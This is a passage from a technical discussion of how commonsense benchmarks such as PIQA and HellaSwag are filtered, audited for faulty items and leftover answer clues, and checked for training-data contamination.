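On Adversarial NLI, a set that people wrote to fool models, training on the filtered set raised scores in three rounds by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points. On seven other measures, the difference from training on the full set was under 3 points in either direction. On the one that covers world knowledge and common sense, the random sample scored highest at 56.4%, compared with 53.9% for the filtered set and 51.8% for the full set.

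So training on filtered data made models rely less on a known shortcut, matching words between sentences, but did little to improve their common sense. Because these results are about what models learn from filtered data, they do not establish that a filtered test measures an ability more accurately, which a benchmark builder needs to know.

### Lower scores without fewer shortcuts

Deleting the questions that a model answers correctly can lower its score even when the benchmark contains no shortcuts. If a model properly works out the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions without shortcuts, deleting those 800 leaves only the 200 it got wrong, so its score falls from 80% to zero.

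AFLite is less crude than this because its classifiers predict only questions they have not trained on, and it leaves many questions that the full model can answer, but it has a similar effect. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may delete questions that are genuinely easy, and they suggest that future filters should consider human accuracy before and after filtering. On SNLI, human accuracy fell by 10 points after filtering, so the remaining questions were also harder for people or had more doubtful answers.

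Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found evidence that questions that survive filtering can have doubtful answers. They filtered the evaluation questions of SNLI and MultiNLI, for which five people had labelled each sentence pair. Annotators agreed less on the surviving questions than on the full sets, and agreement was lower when the filter used a stronger model. Agreement was consistently high on the questions that AFLite removed in its first round.

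Low agreement can mean that a question is subtle, that it is ambiguous, or that the official answer is wrong. Questions with wrong official answers are especially likely to survive filtering, because a good model will disagree with the answer and the question will look hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a warning sign when a weak model beats a strong one on a candidate training question, because the official answer is then often plausible but incorrect.

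Among questions about unusual uses, filtering therefore favours disputed cases, such as whether an upside-down bucket can sweep a floor. Benchmark builders can limit this by having people answer the remaining questions again without seeing the answer key. They can also test models on the answer options alone, before and after filtering. If the answer-only score falls towards chance while human accuracy stays high, filtering has probably removed clues. If the answer-only score barely changes while both models and people do worse with the full question, the test has only become harder or less clear.

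### Comparing models on a filtered test

BERT beat GPT on most other tests but came last on PIQA, whose questions had been filtered using BERT. This filtering removes questions that are easy to predict from one model's embeddings. In Do and Pavlick's WINOVENTI comparison, models shared few of their lower-ranked associations, which also suggests that removing questions that are easy for BERT will leave many that are easy for other models.

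The SNLI results give a rough estimate of how the choice of filter affects model comparisons. BERT trailed RoBERTa by 1.3 points on the full data, 5.6 points after filtering with RoBERTa's embeddings, and 9.6 points after filtering with BERT's. The choice of filter changed the size of the gap but not which model scored higher.

HellaSwag seems to be an exception, because BERT-Large was the filter and still got the highest score. But the other models tested were smaller or older, and did not include RoBERTa. Zellers and colleagues also tried filtering WikiHow questions with BERT-Base, which has a third as many parameters. BERT-Large then scored 63%, compared with 41% when BERT-Large was the filter.

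Phang and colleagues tested the problem most thoroughly, using each of 18 models as the filter on four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, and the commonsense tests Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then evaluated all 18 models on every filtered set. To keep the comparison fair, they trained AFLite's classifiers only on training questions and used them to filter the evaluation questions.

Stronger filters generally lowered the scores of all the models. On MultiNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filter was applied. The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. A model used as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

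Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, since a few questions can change the order of 18 models that all score between 35% and 45%. On the two commonsense tests, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Noise is a less likely explanation for why models dropped under their own filter, because it would have moved some of them up.

Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. They also suggest combining several different models in one filter. This would spread the penalty across those models, but it would take more compute and would not solve the problem of disputed answers, which they found with every filter.

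### How far to filter

Schwartz and Stanovsky object to the aim of filtering as well as the method. They describe filtering and balancing as an arms race in which builders remove the clues that current models use, larger models find fainter ones, and builders filter again. Scores rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, each within a year or two. These gains alone don't show that the newer models relied on fainter clues, since the models may also have had more common sense. The argument that there are always more clues to remove doesn't depend on the scores.

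A tiny set of film reviews might contain only four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four pairs of words without learning what "not" does, and it may then fail on "not very good". To prevent this, the dataset's builder would have to balance pairs of words too, so that "very good" was negative as often as positive, but the labels would then be meaningless.

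The same holds for longer combinations. Some shortcuts remain if the builder balances too little, but balancing every combination leaves no information in the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful middle point exists and whether an algorithm could find it. WinoGrande may have come close to removing all the information, since RoBERTa learned nothing useful from the filtered training questions alone.

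They also argue that full balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. Much of common sense consists of defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These defaults have exceptions, but people should rely on them when they know nothing else about a situation. A model couldn't learn that a hammer is the usual tool for a nail from data in which a hammer was no more likely than a stone to be the right tool.

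This argument is about training data and applies less directly to tests. A model can learn about hammers elsewhere, so a test only has to measure whether it also takes into account that a hammer is inflatable. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend that builders put their effort into large test sets instead of large training sets, and they accept that filtering removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation. But defaults are still part of the ability a test measures, so a builder who filters the unusual cases should leave the usual ones unfiltered.

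### Filtering with current models

Recent benchmark builders mostly filter questions with already trained language models instead of embeddings and linear classifiers. They give the models the questions, often with some necessary information missing, and drop the questions that the models answer correctly. The following examples don't concern object uses, but their procedures would transfer.

*RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents, gave 1,604 questions to three models without the documents and told them to abstain if unsure. It then removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. A commonsense benchmark could do the same by hiding the goal and showing only the answer options. This targets leftover clues more precisely than AFLite does, because a model that can answer without seeing the goal cannot be reasoning about it.

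*HeurekaBench* (2026), which tests AI systems as scientific assistants, discarded multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered correctly when shown the whole question. This filter removes some questions whose answers the models recall from training, but it also removes questions they reason through correctly.

Such rules need adjusting for a test with two options. Two models that guess independently will both be right on a quarter of the questions, and with three models, at least two will be right on half. A PIQA-style benchmark would therefore lose many questions to lucky guesses. AFLite reduces this problem by removing a question only if a high proportion of many predictions are correct. Someone building a benchmark with already trained models could ask them each question several times, with the options in both orders, and remove only the questions they answer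 correctly almost every time.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, addressed the fairness problem by using different models for filtering and testing. It kept only the questions that none of a group of open-weight models could answer, and evaluated proprietary models on them. This avoids the disadvantage BERT had on PIQA, though a proprietary model that resembles one of the filter models could still be at a disadvantage. The answer key at that stage came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools, so questions with a wrong answer in the key would have tended to pass the filter.

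Filtering questions against one model may leave clues that another model can use. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested whether models could answer legal multiple-choice questions from the options alone after the questions had been filtered against a single model. Ten of twelve other models gained almost nothing from the options, but two still exploited them. Neither the phrasing of the prompt nor reasoning at length explained the difference. The same check gave chance-level results on LEXam, another legal test, where every option was a reference of at most 33 characters. Options that short leave little room for a telltale style. Options that only name an object, such as "a teapot" or "a stove", also leave less room for one than PIQA's full-sentence solutions.

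The choice of filter also matters because models differ in how well they use such clues. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that most models beat chance on many multiple-choice benchmarks when they see only the answer options, and that larger models seem better at this. A small classifier may therefore miss clues that the tested models will find.

Even a strong filter becomes outdated quickly. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), whose questions are meant to require searching a collection of documents, removed every question that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer from memory. By the time the paper was written, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of the remaining questions without the documents. Benchmark builders should therefore publish the name and version of each model they filter with, and repeat the check on every new model whose score they report.

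## Checking finished questions for errors and leftover clues

Filtering does not check whether the remaining questions make sense, and questions with a wrong official answer are especially likely to survive it. The builder therefore has to audit the finished set, as does any reader who wants to rely on its scores. The audit should check first that each question has one right answer, then that the text is sound, and finally whether a model can find the answer from the options alone. The last test's score is hard to interpret if the answer key is wrong or the options are garbled, so the other checks should come first.

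HellaSwag is a good example for these steps because many of its questions are faulty, even though its builders took more care than most.

### Whether each question has one right answer

In one HellaSwag question, people walk around a running track and sit down. One of them looks off into the distance, and the model has to choose what he does next: throw a ball up into a pit, lift his arm and walk off the track, yell to an audience, or run down the track into a sand pit. The official answer is the sand pit, but a reader who has not seen the video could just as reasonably choose walking off the track. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) lists the question as an example of ambiguity.

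*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find out how common such questions are. Claude labeled all 10,042 questions in the validation set, which many people use as the test set. The researchers told Claude which ending was meant to be right, so that the labels would not depend on its ability to solve the questions. Claude rejected the official answer in 3.7% of questions, judged another ending equally good in 21.1%, and found all four endings implausible in 4.1%.

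The 21.1% figure is probably too high. For the revised version of the study, Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead and found more than one good answer in 8.0% of questions. Human scores also fit the lower figure better. Someone who understood every question would still have to guess when two endings were equally good. They would lose about 10 points if 21.1% of questions had a second good ending, or 4 points if 8.0% did. People scored 95.6% on the finished benchmark, a loss of only 4.4 points.

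People also disagree about which endings fit a question equally well. Two people labelled the same 100 questions for the revised version and chose the same best ending 86% of the time. But when they listed other endings that fitted equally well, their lists overlapped by only 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical. Chizhov and colleagues considered these labels too subjective to use in further analysis. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks* leaves such judgements out of its automatic check because they tend to produce false alarms. A benchmark builder can have a language model list suspect questions, but people should then discuss each one.

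### Whether the text is sound

Claude also checked whether each question was grammatical and made sense. The table shows the percentage of questions with each fault, for the whole set and for each of its two sources.

| | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7 | 95.7 | 12.9 |
| Ungrammatical right ending | 6.1 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| At least one ungrammatical wrong ending | 39.4 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
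| Nonsensical context | 4.9 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Nonsensical right ending | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| At least one nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5 | 71.1 | 90.9 |

Each question has three wrong endings and only one right one, so we would expect some difference. But if a wrong ending were no more likely to be nonsense than a right one, only about 4% of questions would contain a nonsensical wrong ending. The same calculation for grammatical errors gives about 17%.

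The excess comes from how the builders made the wrong endings. They had GPT continue the passage and relied on it to make mistakes. Endings with mistakes were often garbled in a way that a reader could notice without the context, and an ending without mistakes could be a second good answer. The filter kept endings that BERT could not tell from real ones, but BERT was bad at detecting whether an ending made sense, so both kinds got through.

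Chizhov and colleagues also blame GPT for the ungrammatical contexts in the video part, such as the one in the track question, which breaks off at an uncapitalised "he". This seems mistaken, because the contexts were existing captions and GPT wrote only the endings.

The nonsense figures are less reliable than the grammar figures because the two human labellers agreed only 40% of the time on whether a question had an implausible wrong ending, which is worse than chance. The effect of bad grammar on scores depends on the model. When the right ending contained an error, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, fell from 62% to 52%. Qwen 2.5 32B, a larger model that saw all four endings and answered with a number, scored 92% overall and 93% on the faulty questions.

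Qwen chose the official answer 83% of the time on questions where Claude found no good ending, although a careful reader would have to guess. Claude may have been too strict, or the official endings may contain clues that let a model pick them without common sense.

### Whether a model can answer without the question

The answer-only test looks for clues left in the answer options. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 two-option questions, and a model gets 800 right when it sees everything and 700 right when the builder hides the goals. Guessing would give about 500. The model would be expected to get 700 right if the options gave away the answers to 400 questions and it guessed on the other 600, getting half of them right.

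When Chizhov and colleagues hid the contexts of HellaSwag questions, their ten models scored between 32% and 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. All ten answered the same 18% of the questions correctly. If they had been guessing independently, all ten would have been right on about one question in a million.

In the study's best-known result, 68% of the models' choices, on average, stayed the same when the context was missing. Chizhov and colleagues go too far in inferring from this that the context plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. Qwen 2.5 32B was right 92% of the time with the context and 70% without it. Two unrelated sets of answers with those accuracies would match on about 65% of questions because both are usually right. Qwen's choices matched on 70%, only slightly more.

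The share of unchanged choices is more informative for small models. Llama 3.2 1B gave the same answer with and without the context on 69% of questions, compared with about 36% if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Part of this agreement comes from the scoring method. Chizhov and colleagues counted the ending with the highest average probability per word as a small model's answer, and a model predicts most words in an ending largely from the words just before them. Hiding the context therefore changes the scores less than it would if the model compared the endings directly. Accuracy without the context is easier to interpret than the share of unchanged choices.

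The result also depends on the model used. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran the test with six models from DeepMind. On HellaSwag, the smallest scored 25.8% from the endings alone, which is near chance, so an audit with that model alone would have found nothing wrong. The largest, Gopher, scored 57.0%. Chandak and colleagues reached 87% with a model they trained on the endings. Because a score near chance with one model doesn't rule out leftover clues, builders should use the strongest model available and also train one on the options.

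The table shows Gopher's accuracy on four benchmarks, in percent. Social IQa asks about people's motives and reactions.

| | Guessing | Answers only | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| PIQA | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Social IQa | 33 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 |

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues recommend judging a model by the difference between the last two columns. By that measure, Gopher did far better on WinoGrande than on PIQA, although its full score on PIQA was higher.

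### Leftover clues in PIQA

Other models show the same pattern on PIQA. In *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021), RoBERTa scored 79.5% after training on complete questions and 73.5% after training on the solutions alone. With only the goals, it scored 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Chizhov and colleagues hid the goals, the model they tested lost about 9 points. So these models could get most of their score without the goals, even though PIQA had been filtered with AFLite and its right and wrong solutions were closely matched in length and vocabulary.

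CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of general knowledge, held up much better. From the answers alone, RoBERTa scored 21.8%, barely above the 20% for guessing.

Branco and colleagues looked for single words that would give away the answers in PIQA, but found none common enough to explain the scores. They concluded that less obvious cues remain. They considered and rejected another explanation, that the wrong solutions are nonsensical by themselves.

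Some of PIQA's published examples suggest that the paper dismissed this explanation too quickly. One question asks how to find something lost on the carpet, and the options are to put a solid seal or a hair net on the end of a vacuum cleaner and turn it on. Somebody who sees only the options can still guess the hair net, because a sealed vacuum cleaner is useless. This guess requires some knowledge of how a vacuum cleaner works, but it doesn't require working out how to find a lost object.

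A benchmark builder can tell the two explanations apart by showing people the solutions without the goals. If people also score around 75%, many of the wrong solutions are implausible for any goal, and writers should replace them with actions that make sense for a different goal. If people score near 50% and models do not, the clue is probably in the wording.

### Why a clue does not prove a shortcut

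A score above chance on the answer-only test shows that the options contain some information about the answer, but not that a model uses this information when it can also see the question. In the example with 1,000 questions, the model got 800 right with the goals visible. It could have reached that score by using the clues in all 400 questions that had them, working out 200 of the others and guessing the remaining 400, half of them correctly. It could also have ignored the clues, worked out 600 questions and guessed the other 400, again getting half right.

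For PIQA, the same arithmetic with the scores of 77.1% and 86.4% from Chizhov and colleagues implies that the model worked out between 19% and 73% of the questions. This assumes that the model either knew an answer or guessed, which is too simple, but with a range this wide, the answer-only test can't be used to determine how much the model understood.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models use such clues. From six commonsense datasets with high answer-only scores, they extracted a contrast set of 820 questions on which a model relying on the options would do badly. They found no sign of such reliance in the 12 language models they tested, and argue that models do not reach the top of leaderboards just by exploiting the options. However, a model trained on thousands of questions from one benchmark, like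 the RoBERTa model tested on PIQA, has more opportunity to learn that benchmark's clues.

How a model answers correctly without the question also matters. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice tests, flags shortcuts by a majority vote of three language models that see only the options. Models did much better than usual on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly worse than usual on those the toolkit flagged for shortcuts. A builder who deletes every question a model can answer without the goal will therefore lose many sound, easy questions along with the faulty ones.

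### Whether removing the faults helps

Chizhov and colleagues used their findings to select a subset of HellaSwag called GoldenSwag. They dropped questions with:

- grammar errors anywhere, or a nonsensical context or right ending
- no good ending, several good endings, or an official answer that Claude rejected
- endings of very different lengths
- right answers that at least seven of the ten models had found without the context

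GoldenSwag kept 1,525 HellaSwag questions, or 15.2% of the original set. The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, while the smaller ones scored lower. Without the contexts, the smaller models fell below chance.

GoldenSwag still contains clues. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the endings alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag, higher than the 87% it had reached on HellaSwag. The reason may be that Chizhov and colleagues did not remove questions for having nonsensical wrong endings, probably because so few would have been left. Claude had rated only 4.9% of HellaSwag, or about 490 questions, as high quality, so most GoldenSwag questions must still have some fault.

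Removing the questions that most models had answered correctly without the context may also have created a new clue. The right ending is now often one to which such models assign a low probability, and a model can learn during training to choose low-probability endings. Builders should therefore be as concerned about a score below chance on the answer-only test as about one above it.

Cleaning a benchmark does not necessarily make it better at predicting results on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open-weight models on HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and Social IQa, and on a cleaned or reworded version of each. They checked how well the scores predicted results on eight other tasks, such as keeping track of a character's false belief. Three of the four revised versions ranked the models much as the originals did, and none was reliably better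 at predicting the other tasks. The fourth, a reworded WinoGrande called WinoWhat, ranked the models differently, but its correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original.

Repairs may still be worthwhile. The models in the study had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and even a faulty test can rank models that differ so much. Errors matter more when two models are close in ability, or when a reader wants to know what share of questions a model can really answer. The other tasks were also small, with 31 to about 200 questions each. But Gevers and Daelemans show that builders need separate evidence before presenting a cleaned benchmark as a better guide to what models can do on other tasks.

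### Tests that rewrite the questions

Another way to look for shortcuts is to keep the situation and change what the question asks. For Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HellaSwag-Pro*, a language model and human annotators produced 11,200 variants of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese. In one original question, a woman walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole, and the right ending is that she lifts the weight over her head. The seven variants ask the model to:

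- choose the ending after the event has been reworded
- choose the context when given the ending
- say why she lifted the weight
- put the sentences in order
- choose what she does after deciding not to lift the barbell
- choose what she will *not* do
- recognise that no option fits, because she has forgotten her gloves and postponed her workout

The table shows the percent accuracy on the English questions. The last column uses a form of paired scoring, which counts a variant only if the model also answered the original correctly.

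| | Original questions | Variants | Variant and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6 | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.1 | 66.0 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.0 | 47.8 | 35.1 |

These models are all several generations old. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a true understanding of the commonsense knowledge involved, but the results for individual variants are more mixed. Rewording a question made little difference, so the models were not relying on its exact words. For almost every model, the variant about what the woman will not do and the one in which she changes her mind together accounted for more than half of the loss in accuracy. The models averaged 9.0% accuracy on the first, well below chance, which suggests that they often chose a plausible action despite the word "not".

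But both of these variants turn one of HellaSwag's original wrong endings into the right answer, and many of those endings were faulty. In the barbell example, the official answer for what the woman will not do is "swings and lands in her arms", which is ungrammatical after "will not", whereas the two newly written wrong options fit grammatically. The same ending is also the official answer when she decides not to lift the barbell, although pulling a rope attached to it makes at least as much sense.

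People still scored 96% on the variants, so they usually worked out what the question writers intended. Li and colleagues chose the open-weight models' answers by the probability of the words, so bad grammar in the right ending counted against it. When these models were given three worked examples and reasoned in English before answering, their average score on the English variants rose from 44.1% to 61.7%. The original drop therefore overstates how much common sense they lacked.

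The language model that drafted the variants made many mistakes, such as writing questions with several right answers, and Li and colleagues kept fewer than half of its 24,260 drafts. Benchmark builders need to check rewritten questions as carefully as the originals.

Branco and colleagues instead changed individual words, using a program that substitutes near-synonyms to find versions of a question that a model gets wrong. In a science question, replacing "ability" with "capacity" in one option changed RoBERTa's answer. The program reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 79.5% to 30.6% on PIQA and from 73.8% to 53.6% on CommonsenseQA. Branco and colleagues take the larger drop on PIQA as further evidence of shortcuts.

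This comparison is weaker than it looks because the program searches for replacements that make the model fail, so a score can fall below chance. The program also has more words to replace in PIQA, where solutions average 21 words, than in CommonsenseQA, where an answer may be just "keys". Some replacements may change the meaning or break the grammar, although Branco and colleagues used strict similarity limits to reduce this.

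Another check is to test a model trained on one benchmark on others, where clues peculiar to the first should be useless. A RoBERTa model trained on PIQA scored 55.2% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, but only 23.0% on a four-option science test, where guessing gives 25%. So some of its ability carried over from PIQA, even though PIQA did worst on the answer-only test. Overlap between the questions and the training text explained little of the scores.

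### Why unusual uses are harder to check

People who check a question about a hammer and a nail already know the answer. To check one about an unusual use, they have to imagine what would happen, and they may disagree about whether, for example, a rubber band would hold or snap. When people judged the endings of HellaSwag stories, they agreed fairly well on the best ending but hardly at all on which others were acceptable. Questions about unusual uses depend on judging which options are acceptable, because a clumsy solution can still work.

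Bisk and colleagues define a PIQA question as having exactly one correct solution, but they also describe questions where both solutions may technically be correct and one is merely more convenient. One example is how to make sure that all the clocks in a house are accurate. In one solution, a person stands at a solar clock and shouts the time to someone who adjusts the others. The other solution is to replace the wind-up clocks with digital ones. Shouting would work, so a model that chooses it has missed the writer's unstated preference for less effort, not a physical fact. A benchmark builder can avoid this by asking for the easiest method, or by replacing the less convenient solution with one that fails.

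PIQA removed every question on which its checkers disagreed. This gets rid of faulty questions but can also remove more unusual uses than familiar ones. Suppose a builder has 500 sound questions of each kind and keeps those on which three checkers all choose the intended answer. If each checker is right 97% of the time about familiar uses and 80% of the time about unusual ones, about 456 familiar questions remain but only 256 unusual ones. Unusual uses fall from half of the benchmark to 36%, and the ones that remain are those people found easiest to picture.

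A human score from a majority vote, like PIQA's 94.9%, can also hide disagreement. If three people are each right 85% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. The builder should therefore report how often individuals chose the official answer, separately for usual and unusual uses.

When some checkers disagree with the intended answer, the builder can show them the writer's explanation of why the solution works before deciding whether to keep the question. If they are persuaded, the question is difficult but sound and can stay. If they still think the other option would work, the builder should rewrite or drop the question. If the explanation is doubtful, somebody can try both solutions, which takes a few minutes for most household objects.

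## Finding out whether an unusual use is already in the training text

A use can be unusual to everyone who checks a question and still appear in a language model's training text. PIQA's trick of giving a coaster feet cut from a glue stick could be such a use, if a hobbyist has posted it online. Question writers judge how unusual a use is by what people around them do, but the test depends on how often the training text describes it, and the two can be very different.

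PIQA is especially vulnerable to this problem because its writers took their ideas from a public how-to website. Bisk and colleagues partly foresaw this. They had needed a web search to confirm that some of the models' answers that looked wrong were correct, and they thought it reasonable that methods trained on large web crawls might eventually beat their human score. They added that somebody might match human performance by finding a large source of similar text and training heavily on it, but that this was "not the point".

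### PIQA scores from 2019 to 2026

Models have since caught up with the human score, although the test conditions have changed. In 2019, Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned each model by training it further on PIQA's own training questions. Most later evaluations skip this step and give the model either a handful of solved questions first (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* (2026) describes the usual zero-shot method, in which a program adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the words of each solution, following the goal, and counts the more probable solution as the model's answer.

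The table shows scores under these conditions. The Llama 2 score comes from *Theory-optimal Quantization Based on Flatness* (2026), and the scores for the four newest models come from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). Those four are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

| | Year | Test conditions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Fine-tuned on PIQA | 79.2 |
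| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | Zero-shot | 79.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 2026 | Text completion | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 2026 | Text completion | 95.3 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 2026 | Text completion | 95.3 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 2026 | Text completion | 96.2 |
| People (majority vote) | 2019 | | 94.9 |

Llama 2 7B matched RoBERTa without any fine-tuning. It was a small model for its time, so the table does not show that progress stopped between 2019 and 2023. Three of the four newest models score above the human majority vote, by at most 1.3 points.

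These newest scores are for PIQA's 1,838 development questions, which anyone can download with their answers. Bisk and colleagues kept the answers to the separate test questions hidden. A model that was not fine-tuned on PIQA may still have trained on its questions as part of the web text it learned from.

### Searching the training text for PIQA's questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or the text they came from, in a model's training data. OpenAI checked for it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The researchers had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they flagged every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and checked whether GPT-3 did worse on the rest.

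"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" flagged 29% of PIQA questions for possible overlap with GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the unflagged questions than on the full set, which implies that it scored about 10 points higher on flagged questions than on unflagged ones (3 ÷ 0.29). It could hardly have memorised the answers to the test questions, because PIQA came out after OpenAI had assembled the training text, but that text did include some of the web pages that PIQA's writers had used.

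The researchers doubted that GPT-3 was remembering these pages, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. They suspected that questions copied from a web page were easier, but they could not prove this, so they marked their PIQA results with an asterisk.

Copying could also help a model that has memorized little of its training text. If a writer copies a solution from a website and changes a word to make the wrong answer, the model may have read the right answer's wording but not the wrong one's. A model that favours the more familiar sentence will then be right. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) makes the similar point that having seen a complete sentence in training is more likely to help on PIQA than on other tasks, because PIQA asks for the best continuation. This might partly explain why models do so well on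 PIQA without the goals, but it is probably not the main reason, since Branco and colleagues found that overlap with the training text explained little of RoBERTa's scores.

Later searches used larger collections of text and flagged more questions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* flagged 942 of the 1,838 development questions, or 51%, but both the goal and the solution overlapped with the training text in only 93 of them. Accuracy was slightly lower on the unflagged questions, but it was under 24% on both sets, and guessing gives 50%, so the comparison is hard to interpret. *GLaM* (2021) flagged 902 questions, or 49%.

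*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) flags 55% of PIQA as contaminated and estimates that contamination raised scores by 7.9 to 8.5 points. As with GPT-3, the gain was almost the same for every model size. If the gain came from memorization, the largest model should have gained most, so this again suggests that the flagged questions are easier. The evidence is not conclusive, because a small model may also be able to memorize a short household tip.

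In contrast, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found little overlap between PIQA and a sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The sample had 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than the 1.6 trillion used for GLaM. Educational pages also probably contain few craft tips. The paper also measured overlap differently, by the longest stretch of text that a question shared with a single passage.

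A run of words shared between a question and the training text is weak evidence that a model has read the answer. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out that matching runs of words only shows how much of a test's content appears in the training text. The shared words could be a stock phrase such as "in a large bowl and stir until", which doesn't indicate which tool works.

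Even an unflagged question may not be new to the model. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked 82 datasets against four open text collections but counted only exact matches, so it missed slightly reworded copies that a model could still learn from. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes test problems that reappeared in training data in other languages, sometimes with different numbers. One was a widely shared puzzle about a short journey, with the distance changed from 500 metres to 50.

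The same weakness affects attempts to clean the training data. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) removed overlap with benchmarks by matching runs of 13 tokens before training two small models. This should catch copies of a PIQA question, but a blog post that describes the same trick in other words would stay in the data.

### Testing a model's memory directly

Most companies do not publish their training text, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in what a model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave each of the four newest models in the table five solved questions and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A model that has memorised a test may go on to write out other questions from it. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 85% of OpenBookQA, an elementary science test, including the options and the right answers.

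None of the four models reproduced a complete PIQA question. They reproduced between 0.9% and 4.7% of the goals, but PIQA's goals are short enough that a model could write some of them by chance. ERNIE had the highest PIQA score and reproduced the fewest goals. Its record on other tests is a reason to suspect that it memorised PIQA, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The researchers note that finding no matches does not prove the training data was clean.

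Another method is to quiz models on the original wording of the test questions. For *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), a language model reworded each question, and the tested models had to pick out the original from the reworded versions. A model that does this much better than chance was probably trained on the questions. The quiz normally names the dataset in its instructions, so it may be less sensitive for a new benchmark without an established name.

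Both methods detect only memorization of the benchmark itself. A model trained on a hobby website that describes glue-stick feet, but not on PIQA, would pass both even though the answer was in its training text.

### What a high score can mean

A model that gets the coaster question right could have done so in several ways:

- It has memorised the PIQA question and its answer.
- It has read about the trick elsewhere and recognises it.
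- It has never read about the trick, but works out that slices of a glue stick are firm, flat and equal in height.
- It combines the two, for example by recalling that people put rubber feet on coasters and working out that slices of glue stick would do the same job.

Memorising the question is plainly a shortcut. Recognising a trick from the training text is useful to somebody who wants help with a coaster, but it is not evidence that the model could find a use that nobody has written about, which was the reason for asking about unusual uses.

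The score alone cannot show which of these happened. GPT-3's developers noticed informally that the model had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, even though it did well on PIQA. This was an early sign that PIQA did not measure physical common sense in general. People rarely write that cheese doesn't melt in a fridge, but how-to websites are full of the kind of advice that PIQA asks about.

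Changing a detail so that the trick no longer works can help distinguish recognition from reasoning. If the question offers a bottle of liquid glue instead of a glue stick, a model that merely links glue with coaster feet may still choose it, while a model that considers the material should reject it because a liquid can't be sliced. Failing this check is good evidence that the model was relying on recognition, but passing does not prove that it would have thought of the trick by itself.

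### Gaps between languages in Global PIQA

The opposite problem also occurs: a use can be ordinary to millions of people and rare in the training text, because few of them write about it online or because they write in a language that the text barely covers. *Global PIQA*, which over 350 researchers wrote mostly by hand, gives some idea of how much this matters. It has two splits:

- The non-parallel split has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties. Contributors wrote them directly in their own languages, with two options each. About 60% involve something specific to a culture, such as a local food or custom.
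- The parallel split has 103 questions about everyday physics, time, space and counting, with four options each. The organisers wrote them in English, used Gemini to translate them into the other languages, and had native speakers correct the translations.

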